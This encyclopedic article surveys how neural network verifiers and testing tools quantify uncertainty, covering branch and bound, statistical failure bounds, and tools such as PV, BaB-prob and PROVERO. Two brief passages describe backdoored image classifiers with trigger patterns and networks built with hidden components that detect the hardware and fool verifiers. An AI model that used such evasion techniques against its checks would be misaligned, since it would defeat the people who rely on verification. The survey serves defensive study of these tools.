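# Uncertainty quantification in neural network testing and verification tools

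## What verifiers and tests report, and what they leave uncertain

Uncertainty quantification puts a number, usually a probability, on how far off a result may be. For neural networks, it applies to the results of verifiers, which try to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in some set, and of testing tools, which run the network on particular inputs and count the failures. Engineers use both before they trust a network to keep two aircraft apart or to read a traffic sign, but neither gives the probability that the network will fail in use. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), written by participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the trade-offs between methods. Testing gives no formal guarantee, while formal verification gives one but works poorly on large networks. Statistical methods suit complex systems better, but they may miss rare events, and they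 rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

### Networks, requirements and verdicts

Verification tools model a neural network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns another list, such as a steering command or one score for each possible label. The network alternates between computing weighted sums of the incoming numbers, with weights fixed by training, and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Most verification work assumes this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its ReLU.

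*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines a requirement, or specification, as a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ), where the output f(x) must satisfy Ψ for every input x that satisfies Φ. The standard example is local robustness, where Φ covers all images within a small distance of a given photograph and Ψ requires the network to give them all the same label as the photograph.

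Given a network and a requirement, a verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Holds" means it has a proof covering every input the requirement applies to. "Violated" means it has found a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means it has neither, often because time ran out. At VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, a specification file describes what a counterexample would look like, so a tool reports UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when the requirement holds and SAT when the network violates it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

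A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a violating input exists, so a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A verifier is complete if it returns "holds" for every requirement that is true. These definitions follow *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025).

One very small network will serve for comparing methods from here on:

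f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the requirement f(x) ≤ 1.5.

The network has a single neuron, and both its weights equal 1. It breaks the requirement wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, for example at (1, 1), where the output is 2. These points fill a triangle in one corner of the input square. The triangle's two short sides have length 0.5, so its area is 1/8, and the square's area is 4. If the two inputs are independent and each uniform between −1 and 1, the violation probability (the chance that a random input breaks the requirement) is 1/8 divided by 4, which is 1/32 or about 3.1%.

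### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Most leading verifiers start with bound propagation. The tool takes the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value each neuron can take. In the two-input example, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. If the requirement were f(x) ≤ 2.5, the tool could return "holds" for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The actual limit, 1.5, falls inside the output range, so the bound can't show whether the requirement holds.

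Ranges computed this way are often wider than the true ranges. For example, the slightly larger network g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) computes the absolute value of x₁ + x₂ and never exceeds 2. Simple ranges put each neuron between 0 and 2, and so the total between 0 and 4, because they ignore that the two neurons are never positive together. The strongest tools therefore bound neurons with straight lines instead of constants. When s runs from −2 to 2, ReLU(s) never rises above (s + 2)/2. Adding this line for s = x₁ + x₂ to the same line for −s cancels s and leaves 2, the true maximum. Linear bounds seldom cancel this neatly in deep networks, and according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), they are sound but may be too loose to certify a requirement on their own.

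Splitting, which the literature calls branch and bound, handles the remaining cases. The tool divides the input set, or separates the cases where a neuron's sum is positive from those where it is negative, and computes tighter bounds for each part. In the two-input example, cutting the square at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 gives four quarters. In three of them at least one input is zero or less, so the sum cannot exceed 1 and the requirement holds. In the fourth the bound is still 2, and running the network at that quarter's outer corner gives an output of 2, which is a counterexample, so the verdict is "violated". A proof would need every part to pass, so one violating part is enough to refute the requirement. The number of parts can grow exponentially, so verifiers tighten the bounds after each split and use heuristics to discard parts early, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron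 Relaxation* (2026) describes.

At VNN-COMP 2026 the best tools again combined linear bounds with splitting on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, showing that 1,982 requirements held and that the networks violated 1,182. Konstantin Kaulen, a co-author of the competition's report, entered a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and tightens them by optimisation, but never splits. It settled 1,551 problems and proved only 544 requirements. Some of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The winner's 94% does not estimate how often verification succeeds in general, because benchmark proposers choose problems for their difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report that in one set of 60, α,β-CROWN had already failed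 to solve three in every ten problems within 1,000 seconds. For networks too large to verify, two of the entrants (NNV and its successor n2v) can fall back on conformal prediction, which uses held-out samples to give a probabilistic guarantee.

### What a test suite measures

A test suite gives the share of its own cases that fail. Suppose a tester runs the two-input example on inputs drawn independently and uniformly at random. Each test passes with probability 31/32, so 20 tests all pass with probability (31/32)²⁰, about 53%. A verifier would find the fault almost instantly. It takes 95 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

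Testers can also search for failures, for instance by repeatedly adjusting an input in whichever direction raises the output. In the two-input example, this search ends at (1, 1) if it starts where x₁ + x₂ is positive. It makes no progress from the other half of the square, where the output is always zero and no small step raises it. Several VNN-COMP tools run a similar search before they attempt a proof. Finding a failure shows that failures exist but doesn't give their rate, because the inputs weren't drawn at random, and finding none doesn't prove that there are none. The entrant SobolBox nonetheless reports UNSAT after a failed search, in which it samples the input set and refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, without quantifying the confidence. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition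 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 incorrect results from SobolBox, against 5 and 2 for the only other tools with any.

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that estimates how many inputs violate a requirement rather than only checking whether one exists. It works on binarised networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1, by translating the network and requirement into a logical formula and approximately counting the formula's solutions. Dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of a violation, provided that all inputs are equally likely. Baluta, Shen and colleagues also applied NPAQ to networks with a planted backdoor, which are trained to output an attacker's chosen label whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. They found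 that the attack's success rate on a test set could differ markedly from its rate over all images that carry the trigger. The method needs a lot of computation. With a limit of 24 hours per problem, NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems, on networks of at most about 51,000 weights.

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso offer the informal hypothesis that a failure rate is the right thing to ask for. They argue that because training is a random process, a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly over its whole input space, and that a network that fails only on extremely unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. This argument works when inputs arise naturally, but it is much weaker when an attacker can choose the unlikely input every time.

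### Where uncertainty enters

The two-input example has an exact violation probability only because its definition settles several things that are uncertain in practice. One is the input, since nobody knows which point of the square will come next. The weights are also uncertain, because training on a different sample of data would have produced somewhat different ones. If both weights had been 0.7 instead of 1, the largest possible output would be 1.4 and the requirement would hold.

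The violation probability also depends on the input distribution. The figure of 1/32 assumes independent inputs. If the two inputs were always equal, the probability would be 1/8, and if one were always the negative of the other, it would be zero. Each input taken alone is uniform between −1 and 1 in all three cases, so a tester who records the two inputs separately cannot tell them apart. The finite sample adds further uncertainty, since 20 clean tests are compatible with a violation probability of 3.1% and also with one of zero.

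Numerical error affects proofs as much as tests. A proof concerns the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In double precision (64-bit numbers), rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier whose bounds are correct for the real-valued network may still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. They also built networks with a hidden component that detects features of the machine, such as its precision or order of operations, and changes the network's behaviour. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly. Those networks were built as deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often ordinary networks have this problem. Outside such attacks, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples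 that broke a requirement on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026 the organisers responded with a stricter rule: a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs still earns its points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a rival's proof. One remedy is to analyse the program code that the network compiles to, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes this approach, but according to the paper, certifying a whole implementation this way is still a long way off.

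Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, NeuralSAT gave 94, and nnenum gave 58. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, partly because of a late fault in its code for writing out counterexamples. These counts probably miss some errors, because nobody knows the true answer to most problems in advance, and a wrong "holds" is discovered only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. For this reason, the competition includes some problems with known answers, such as 100 logic puzzles rewritten as networks.

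Writers on uncertainty usually divide these sources into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more information does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the observer does not know. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) links aleatoric uncertainty with repeating the same experiment many times, and epistemic uncertainty, in machine learning, mostly with the network's weights, which more training data would determine more precisely. In the two-input example, uncertainty about which input arrives next is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the violation probability is 3.1% or zero is epistemic. More tests reduce the second uncertainty but do not change the probability itself. Rounding could count as either kind, because it is fixed and knowable on one machine with a set order of operations, but effectively random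 where parallel hardware changes the order from run to run.

A coin toss looks aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a particular model of analysis.

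Machine-learning researchers often compute the two parts from entropy, which expresses in bits how undecided a forecast is: 1 bit for fifty-fifty and 0 for certainty. For a model whose weights θ are themselves uncertain, the usual formula is

total entropy of the forecast = average entropy of the forecasts for each θ + the remainder.

The average entropy of the individual versions' forecasts is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest of the combined forecast's entropy is called epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally credible versions of a network give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that an image shows a stop sign. The combined forecast is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement between them accounts for the other 0.53. If both versions had given 0.5, the whole bit would be aleatoric. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024),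 in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that with limited data the epistemic term only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate may be very inaccurate. They also show that researchers use the same two words for several different quantities, so it is worth checking which quantity a tool computes, whatever its label.

### Guarantees with an ε and a δ

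Statistical methods for networks mostly report that, with confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability is at most ε. Here ε limits how often future inputs break the requirement, and δ limits the chance that a misleading random sample led to a false statement.

The simplest such guarantee comes from tests that all pass. Let p be the unknown violation probability, and let a tester draw n inputs independently from the input distribution. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were larger than ε, that probability would be smaller than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Now choose ε so that (1 − ε)ⁿ equals δ. Solving for ε gives the zero-failure rule:

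ε = 1 − δ^(1/n), or equivalently n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

A tester who announces "p is at most ε" only after a clean run makes a false announcement with probability at most δ.

Twenty clean tests at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) give ε = 13.9%, which is a true but weak bound for the two-input example, where the real failure rate is 3.125%. After 95 clean tests the rule gives ε = 3.10%, slightly below the real rate, so the reported bound would be false. The probability of 95 clean tests on this network is 4.9%, within the 5% that the tester accepted. The confidence level describes the procedure over many possible samples, not the probability that this particular network is safe, which would require a prior belief about p. The rule also assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand and did not change the network, so it no longer applies if a developer retrains until the same tests come out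 clean.

When some tests fail, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If k of n tests fail, the upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have probability δ/2. Three failures in 100 tests give an interval from 0.6% to 8.5% at 95% confidence. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use all of δ for that end, and with k = 0 this gives the zero-failure rule. The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ for every n and p. It is somewhat wider than necessary because failures come in whole numbers, so the probabilities can rarely match δ exactly.

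The zero-failure rule gives the cost of any target directly:

| Largest violation probability ε | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |
| 0.000000001 | about 3.0 billion | about 6.9 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of tests required by 2.3, whereas lowering the failure-rate bound ε by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten. The number also rises if a test fails. Claiming ε = 0.001 at 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 tests with no failures and 9,230 with one.

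Baluta and colleagues also use ε and δ, but for a stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated count is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. A limit of 0.001 on the violation rate doesn't distinguish a true rate of 0.0009 from zero, whereas a relative error must be small even when violations are extremely rare. Baluta and colleagues show that no efficient sampling method can guarantee such a small relative error for every network unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

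Whether billions of tests are feasible depends on how long each one takes. A small network tested alone can process 6.9 billion inputs in about 80 days at a thousand runs per second. Simulating a whole flight or car journey at one second per run would take about 219 years for the same number of tests. Each test must also be an independent draw from the distribution the system will meet in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, so replaying the same recordings does not increase n.

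## Guaranteed bounds on the probability of failure: PV and BaB-prob

Random testing always leaves a chance δ that the sample was misleading. A verifier can remove that chance if it has a formula for the input distribution, because it can then calculate the probability of whole regions of inputs instead of sampling points from them. If it can also prove which regions are safe and which are unsafe, it can return guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the violation probability.

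### Two starting points from 2019

NPAQ, the tool that counts violating inputs of binarised networks, came close to this. It randomly divides the violating inputs into small buckets, uses a logic solver to count the contents of one, and scales up the count. Its δ comes from that random division. Baluta and colleagues ran it on networks with one to three internal layers of 50 to 200 units, and left weighting inputs unequally to later work. In one case study, they counted the slightly altered images that a network misclassified before and after applying two defences that train the network on such images. The defended networks were less robust than the undefended one.

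PROVEN, which Lily Weng and colleagues published in the same year, starts from the linear bounds that ordinary verifiers already compute. In the two-input example, write s for x₁ + x₂. The output can exceed 1.5 only where its upper bound, (s + 2)/2, does, which means s must exceed 1. For independent uniform inputs, that region is a triangle with short sides of length 1 and has probability 1/8. The lower bound is s itself, so the output exceeds 1.5 wherever s does, which has probability 1/32. The bracket is therefore [0.031, 0.125], and the calculation is almost instant. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, credit PROVEN with the best scalability among methods that calculate such bounds without sampling. However, PROVEN never splits the problem, so it cannot narrow a bracket that is too wide to settle the question.

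### How PV adds up boxes

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) narrow the bounds on the probability of failure by splitting the input space. Their algorithm, PV (Probabilistic Verification), uses boxes, which are regions where each input has its own range. The probability of a box is easy to calculate. For independent inputs, it is the product of the probabilities of the ranges.

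1. Start with the whole input space as one undecided box and the bracket [0, 1].
2. Take a batch of undecided boxes, the most probable first, and compute bounds on the network's output over each of them. PV uses CROWN, a standard linear-bound method, for this step.
3. If the bounds prove that every input in a box breaks the requirement, add the box's probability to the lower end of the bracket. If they prove that every input meets it, subtract the probability from the upper end.
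4. Cut each box that remains undecided in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The bounds are valid throughout the run, so a user can stop once they are close enough together. Unbounded inputs need special treatment only in the choice of where to cut. PV cuts an unbounded range at zero, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining unbounded piece has too little probability to matter.

In the two-input example, the output bounds of each box are exact because the output is smallest at the box's lower left corner and largest at its upper right corner. Each round in the table halves both sides of every undecided box, which is equivalent to two of PV's cuts.

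| Round | Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Bracket on the violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | [0, 0.25] |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | [0, 0.0625] |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | [0.0156, 0.0469] |
| 4 | 0.125 | 4 | [0.0234, 0.0391] |

Round 1 is the ordinary verifier's cut into quarters, three of which pass. After round 2, only the box from 0.5 to 1 on both inputs is undecided. Round 3 cuts that box into four. One piece is safe, two straddle the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and the piece from 0.75 to 1 on both inputs gives outputs between 1.5 and 2. The table counts this last piece as failing, which gives the first nonzero lower bound. PV's test would leave the piece undecided and cut it again, because its lowest corner gives exactly 1.5 and meets the requirement. The table ignores that corner because a single point has probability zero. The true probability of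 failure, 0.03125, lies between the bounds in every round, and each later round halves the gap between them.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound, which follows from step 3, where a box counts only after a proof about all of its inputs. They also prove that PV eventually decides whether the violation probability is at most a given number, provided that the inputs landing exactly on the limit have probability zero and the given number does not equal the true probability. In the example, PV would never decide whether the violation probability is at most 1/32, because it would tighten the bracket around 1/32 forever. The second proof also requires that PV keep cutting along every input. The cutting rule that ran fastest in their experiments does not guarantee this, but a variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals does, at similar speed.

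PV can also combine several brackets. A common fairness test requires that a disadvantaged group receive a favourable decision at least 0.8 times as often as an advantaged group. If the first group's rate lies in [0.42, 0.45] and the second's in [0.48, 0.50], the ratio lies between 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 and 0.45/0.48 = 0.94, so the network passes. If the range for the ratio contained 0.8, PV would refine both brackets and check again.

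### What the brackets cost

Boetius and colleagues ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Their main test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small collision-avoidance networks for crewless aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. They asked how often three of these networks break a standard requirement on the "clear of conflict" advisory when inputs are uniformly distributed. For comparison, they quoted results from ProVe_SLR, which computes the rate exactly, and ran ε-ProVe, which uses sampling to produce an upper bound at 99.9% confidence.

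| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate, and time to compute it | ε-ProVe's upper bound, and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, 20 s |
| N5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, 57 s |

For N4,3 and N5,8, PV had a tighter upper bound after ten seconds than ε-ProVe reached in about a minute, and PV's bound has no error probability δ. PV was both faster and tighter in 13 of the 36 cases. However, at a thousand runs a second, a million random tests take 17 minutes and would place the failure rate for N4,3 within about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence, far closer than PV comes in an hour. PV's advantage is that its bounds are certain, which matters most when even a small chance of a false claim is unacceptable.

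PV is much faster than earlier verifiers that also give guaranteed bounds. SpaceScanner, which divides the input space into flat-sided regions, took 33 minutes on average to bound the probability of each possible advisory when two inputs of an ACAS Xu network vary slightly. PV took 21 seconds on weaker hardware, although Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference inputs because the original data is not public. On a fairness benchmark with two or three inputs and networks of one or two neurons, PV's median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare, which was introduced with the benchmark. PV also solved four problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes.

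These networks have few inputs, which matters because the number of boxes needed grows steeply with the number of inputs. In the two-input example, each round doubles the number of boxes that straddle the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and halves their total probability. With d inputs, halving every side cuts a box into 2^d pieces, of which roughly 2^(d−1) still straddle the boundary. Making the bracket ten times narrower therefore takes about 10^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 10 times as many for two inputs and 10,000 times as many for five. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, cutting every side just once would produce 2^784 boxes. PV needs fewer boxes than this count suggests because it cuts only along the inputs that most tighten the output bounds, but the number still grows steeply as inputs are added.

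Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how PV's running time depends on the number of inputs and the size of the network. The networks predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using between one and eight inputs such as age, sex and working hours, and PV must check the fairness ratio between the sexes. Each input takes a limited number of values, so a program could try every combination, of which there are 2 for one input, 38,000 for four and 2.4 billion for eight. This is faster than PV for up to three inputs and slower from four. PV solved every problem with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but did not solve the eight-input problem within an hour. Enlarging the network, up to 10,000 neurons in one layer, hardly changed the time for four inputs. Boetius and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the larger networks predicted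 no better and may have boundaries as simple as those of the small ones.

### Splitting on neurons: BaB-prob

Like many ordinary verifiers, BaB-prob splits on whether a neuron's weighted sum is negative, so the neuron is linear in each branch. In the two-input example, one split is enough to find the exact probability of failure. Where s is negative, the output is 0 and no violation is possible. Where s is zero or more, the output equals s, and the probability that s exceeds 1.5 is exactly 1/32. PV's bounds never quite reach 1/32, because no finite set of boxes exactly fits a diagonal boundary.

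For larger networks, BaB-prob starts with a single branch covering all inputs. In each branch, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the output and on each neuron it has already split on. The branch's lower probability bound is the probability that the pessimistic linear bounds satisfy both the requirement and the branch's sign conditions. The upper probability bound uses the optimistic linear bounds in the same way. BaB-prob adds the probability bounds over all branches and compares the totals with a threshold, such as a 95% probability that the requirement holds. If the totals do not show whether the threshold is met, it takes the branch with the widest gap between its probability bounds and splits it on another neuron.

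The choice of neuron to split matters, because the lines for a neuron deep in the network may be loose. Wang and Tsiotras measure this with the uncertainty level: the probability that a neuron's upper line is zero or more while its lower line is negative, so the lines don't determine its sign. Suppose the two-input network's output feeds a second neuron whose sum is ReLU(s) − 0.5. The earlier lines put this sum between s − 0.5 and s/2 + 0.5, so its sign is undetermined when s lies between −1 and 0.5. For uniform inputs, the uncertainty level is 0.59. After a split on the first neuron, the upper and lower lines coincide and the level falls to zero.

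One version of BaB-prob, called "ordered", works through the network layer by layer, which guarantees an uncertainty level of zero at every split. The other version uses a score from ordinary verification to rank neurons by how much a split should improve the output bound, then splits the best-ranked neuron whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. The second version exists because a low uncertainty level limits only one source of looseness, as Wang and Tsiotras acknowledge, and so does not ensure a narrow bracket. This version needed up to a hundred times fewer splits on convolutional networks, but the ordered version usually did better on fully connected networks.

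The soundness proof shows that each branch's bounds are correct and that the branch probabilities add up to the whole. The completeness proof relies on the network having finitely many neurons. Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed sign, the linear bounds are exact, the lower and upper bounds on the probability meet, and BaB-prob must stop. This can take up to 2ⁿ branches for n neurons, so BaB-prob is guaranteed to finish but may take a long time.

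Both proofs assume that BaB-prob knows the probability of each branch exactly. A branch is a region with many slanted sides, and its probability has no simple formula when there are many inputs. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities from 100,000 random samples each, so the bounds again hold only with confidence 1 − δ. They report a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ for more than 99.5% of the problems solved. This confidence is approximate because the calculation uses the sampled probabilities in place of the true ones and the program keeps running until the confidence is high enough. The problems counted as solved include the few that ended below that level.

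Wang and Tsiotras gave each tool 120 seconds per problem on a computer with a graphics processor. Each problem adds small Gaussian noise to one input, and the tool must determine whether the requirement still holds with probability at least 95%. The table shows the share of problems each tool solved in five benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, ranked |
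|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| acasxu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (handwritten digits) | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| cifar100 (colour photographs) | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

PV performs better with four or five inputs, and BaB-prob performs better with 30 or more. Small noise around one image leaves most neurons with a fixed sign, so BaB-prob can have few neurons to split on even when the image has thousands of pixels. This advantage shrinks as networks get deeper and wider. On handwritten digits, the ordered version of BaB-prob settled every problem for networks with two layers of 256 neurons, but only 57% for networks with ten layers of 1,024. On colour photographs, the ranked version settled 33% for the largest convolutional network, while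 PROVEN settled 3% and PV none. The comparison may understate PV's performance somewhat, because PV gains speed by processing many boxes at once and these runs used batches of only four or eight, but no batch size would make up the difference with 784 inputs.

### Boxes that follow the boundary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to dividing the input space. Their probabilistic hulls are boxes aligned with a Gaussian input distribution, so a standard formula gives the probability of each. As in PV, adding up the probabilities of the safe and unsafe hulls gives bounds on the probability of failure. The new part is that the algorithm chooses more carefully where to cut an undecided hull.

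It first runs the network on random points in the hull. If some are safe and some unsafe, a boundary must pass between them, and the algorithm draws more points and keeps mostly those whose outputs lie close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that predicts the output by applying a series of tests such as "is x₁ below 0.4?". Each test cuts the hull, and the tree's final groups become the new hulls. A cut that follows the boundary leaves large hulls entirely on one side, where CROWN can prove them safe or unsafe in one step. The samples only determine where to cut, and every hull that counts towards the bracket still has a proof, so an unlucky sample can slow the algorithm but cannot make the bracket false.

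On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues obtained brackets 0.015 to 0.076 wide in 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through the layers and handles only ReLU networks, gave brackets 0.046 to 0.120 wide in 145 to 747 seconds, though it ran on ordinary processors while the new method used a graphics card. A basic branch-and-bound method modelled on PV finished none of the nine within two hours. It always cuts the longest side, a rule Boetius and colleagues had found slower than the one they chose for their own experiments, so the result does not show how PV itself would perform. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, and that network gave their narrowest bracket.

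The method performs worse with nine inputs. For a controller that lands a rocket, one bracket was 0.079 wide and another was 0.65 wide, which is almost useless for judging safety. ProbStar's brackets on the same problems were 0.36 to 0.83 wide. Li and colleagues accept that their method still scales poorly with input dimension in the worst case. One cause they observed is a hull that the boundary barely touches at one corner, because the algorithm can need many cuts to prove most of that hull safe.

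### Which input distributions the tools accept

The hull method needs Gaussian inputs. BaB-prob is easiest to apply to Gaussian inputs, because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. With sampling, it can use any distribution a program can draw samples from.

PV accepts any input distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box. This covers lists of discrete values, independent inputs with standard distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on a few others. Correlated Gaussian inputs do not qualify directly, so Boetius and colleagues generate them from independent ones with a weighted sum and treat that sum as an extra first layer of the network. The same method handles the two-input example when both inputs are always equal. The network then has a single uniform input u and an output of ReLU(2u), and cuts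 at 0, 0.5 and 0.75 give the exact violation probability of 1/8.

In the census benchmark, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the data. PV's bounds are guaranteed for that fitted model, but their accuracy for real people depends on how well the model describes them. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so image benchmarks add noise to a single photograph instead. Probability boxes need only bounds on the input distribution, not an exact formula. PV also calculates the probabilities of its input boxes in floating-point arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues note that they have not accounted for rounding errors.

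## Estimating the probability of failure by sampling: PROVERO, SAVER and randomised smoothing

PV and BaB-prob both need the network's weights, and both slow down as the number of inputs or neurons grows. A tool that only runs the network on random inputs avoids both problems. It needs a way to draw those inputs, and its running time is the number of runs multiplied by the time each run takes, so it can handle networks with millions of neurons. However, each result again holds only with confidence 1 − δ.

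### PROVERO: above or below a threshold

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which, unlike NPAQ, works on any kind of network. The user picks a threshold θ, a margin η and a confidence level 1 − δ. If the violation probability p is at most θ, PROVERO returns Yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is above θ + η, it returns No with at least the same probability. Between θ and θ + η it may return either. The margin is necessary because no finite sample can reliably distinguish a probability just below θ from one just above it.

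The obvious method is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sampled proportion is far from the true one. With their bound, the method takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² runs. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is more than 55 million runs, or over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image classifier. This number does not depend on how far p is from θ, although far fewer runs are enough when the gap is large. For example, PROVERO needs 4,246 runs when θ is 0.1 and p is 0.3.

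The saving comes from easier tests that PROVERO tries before the hard one. Each test takes two values, θ₁ < θ₂, and uses

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′)

runs to tell "p is at most θ₁" from "p is above θ₂", by comparing the share of violations with a cut-off between the two values. Here δ′ is δ divided by the largest number of tests that PROVERO might need, so the chances of error add up to at most δ. The wider the interval, the fewer the runs. The sequence is:

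1. Test the interval from 0 to θ. If the share of violations is below the cut-off, return Yes.
2. Test the interval from θ + η to 1. If the share is above the cut-off, return No.
3. Halve both intervals, keeping the ends next to θ and θ + η fixed, and repeat.
4. When both intervals have shrunk to width η, run one last test on the interval from θ to θ + η.

Suppose a user asks whether the two-input example breaks its requirement at most 10% of the time, with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The true answer is yes, because p is 1/32.

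| Interval tested | Runs | Cut-off | Likely result when p = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 144 | 0 | Undecided, unless all 144 runs pass (about a 1% chance) |
| 0.11 to 1 | 36 | 0.37 | Undecided |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,993 | 0.073 | Yes |

The check takes 2,173 runs, compared with about 553,000 for the direct estimate. The first test applies the zero-failure rule with a looser bound, so it needs 144 runs without a failure, while the exact rule would need 68. When p is very close to θ, PROVERO has to continue to the last test and saves almost no runs.

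Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 networks for handwritten digits, with up to about 90,000 neurons, and on five standard photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million neurons. They drew inputs uniformly from a small region around a correctly classified image, so p is the share of nearby images that the network mislabels. With a limit of 10 minutes per digit and 33 minutes per photograph, PROVERO returned Yes or No in more than 95% of cases. For the digits, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it used about 80,000 runs per image on average, 687 times fewer than the direct estimate. For the photographs, with θ and η both at 0.001, the reported averages were about 640,000 to 750,000 runs. ERAN, a conventional verifier, ran out of time on all five photograph classifiers. It also reached no verdict on more than half the digit images when the allowed change per pixel exceeded 0.05.

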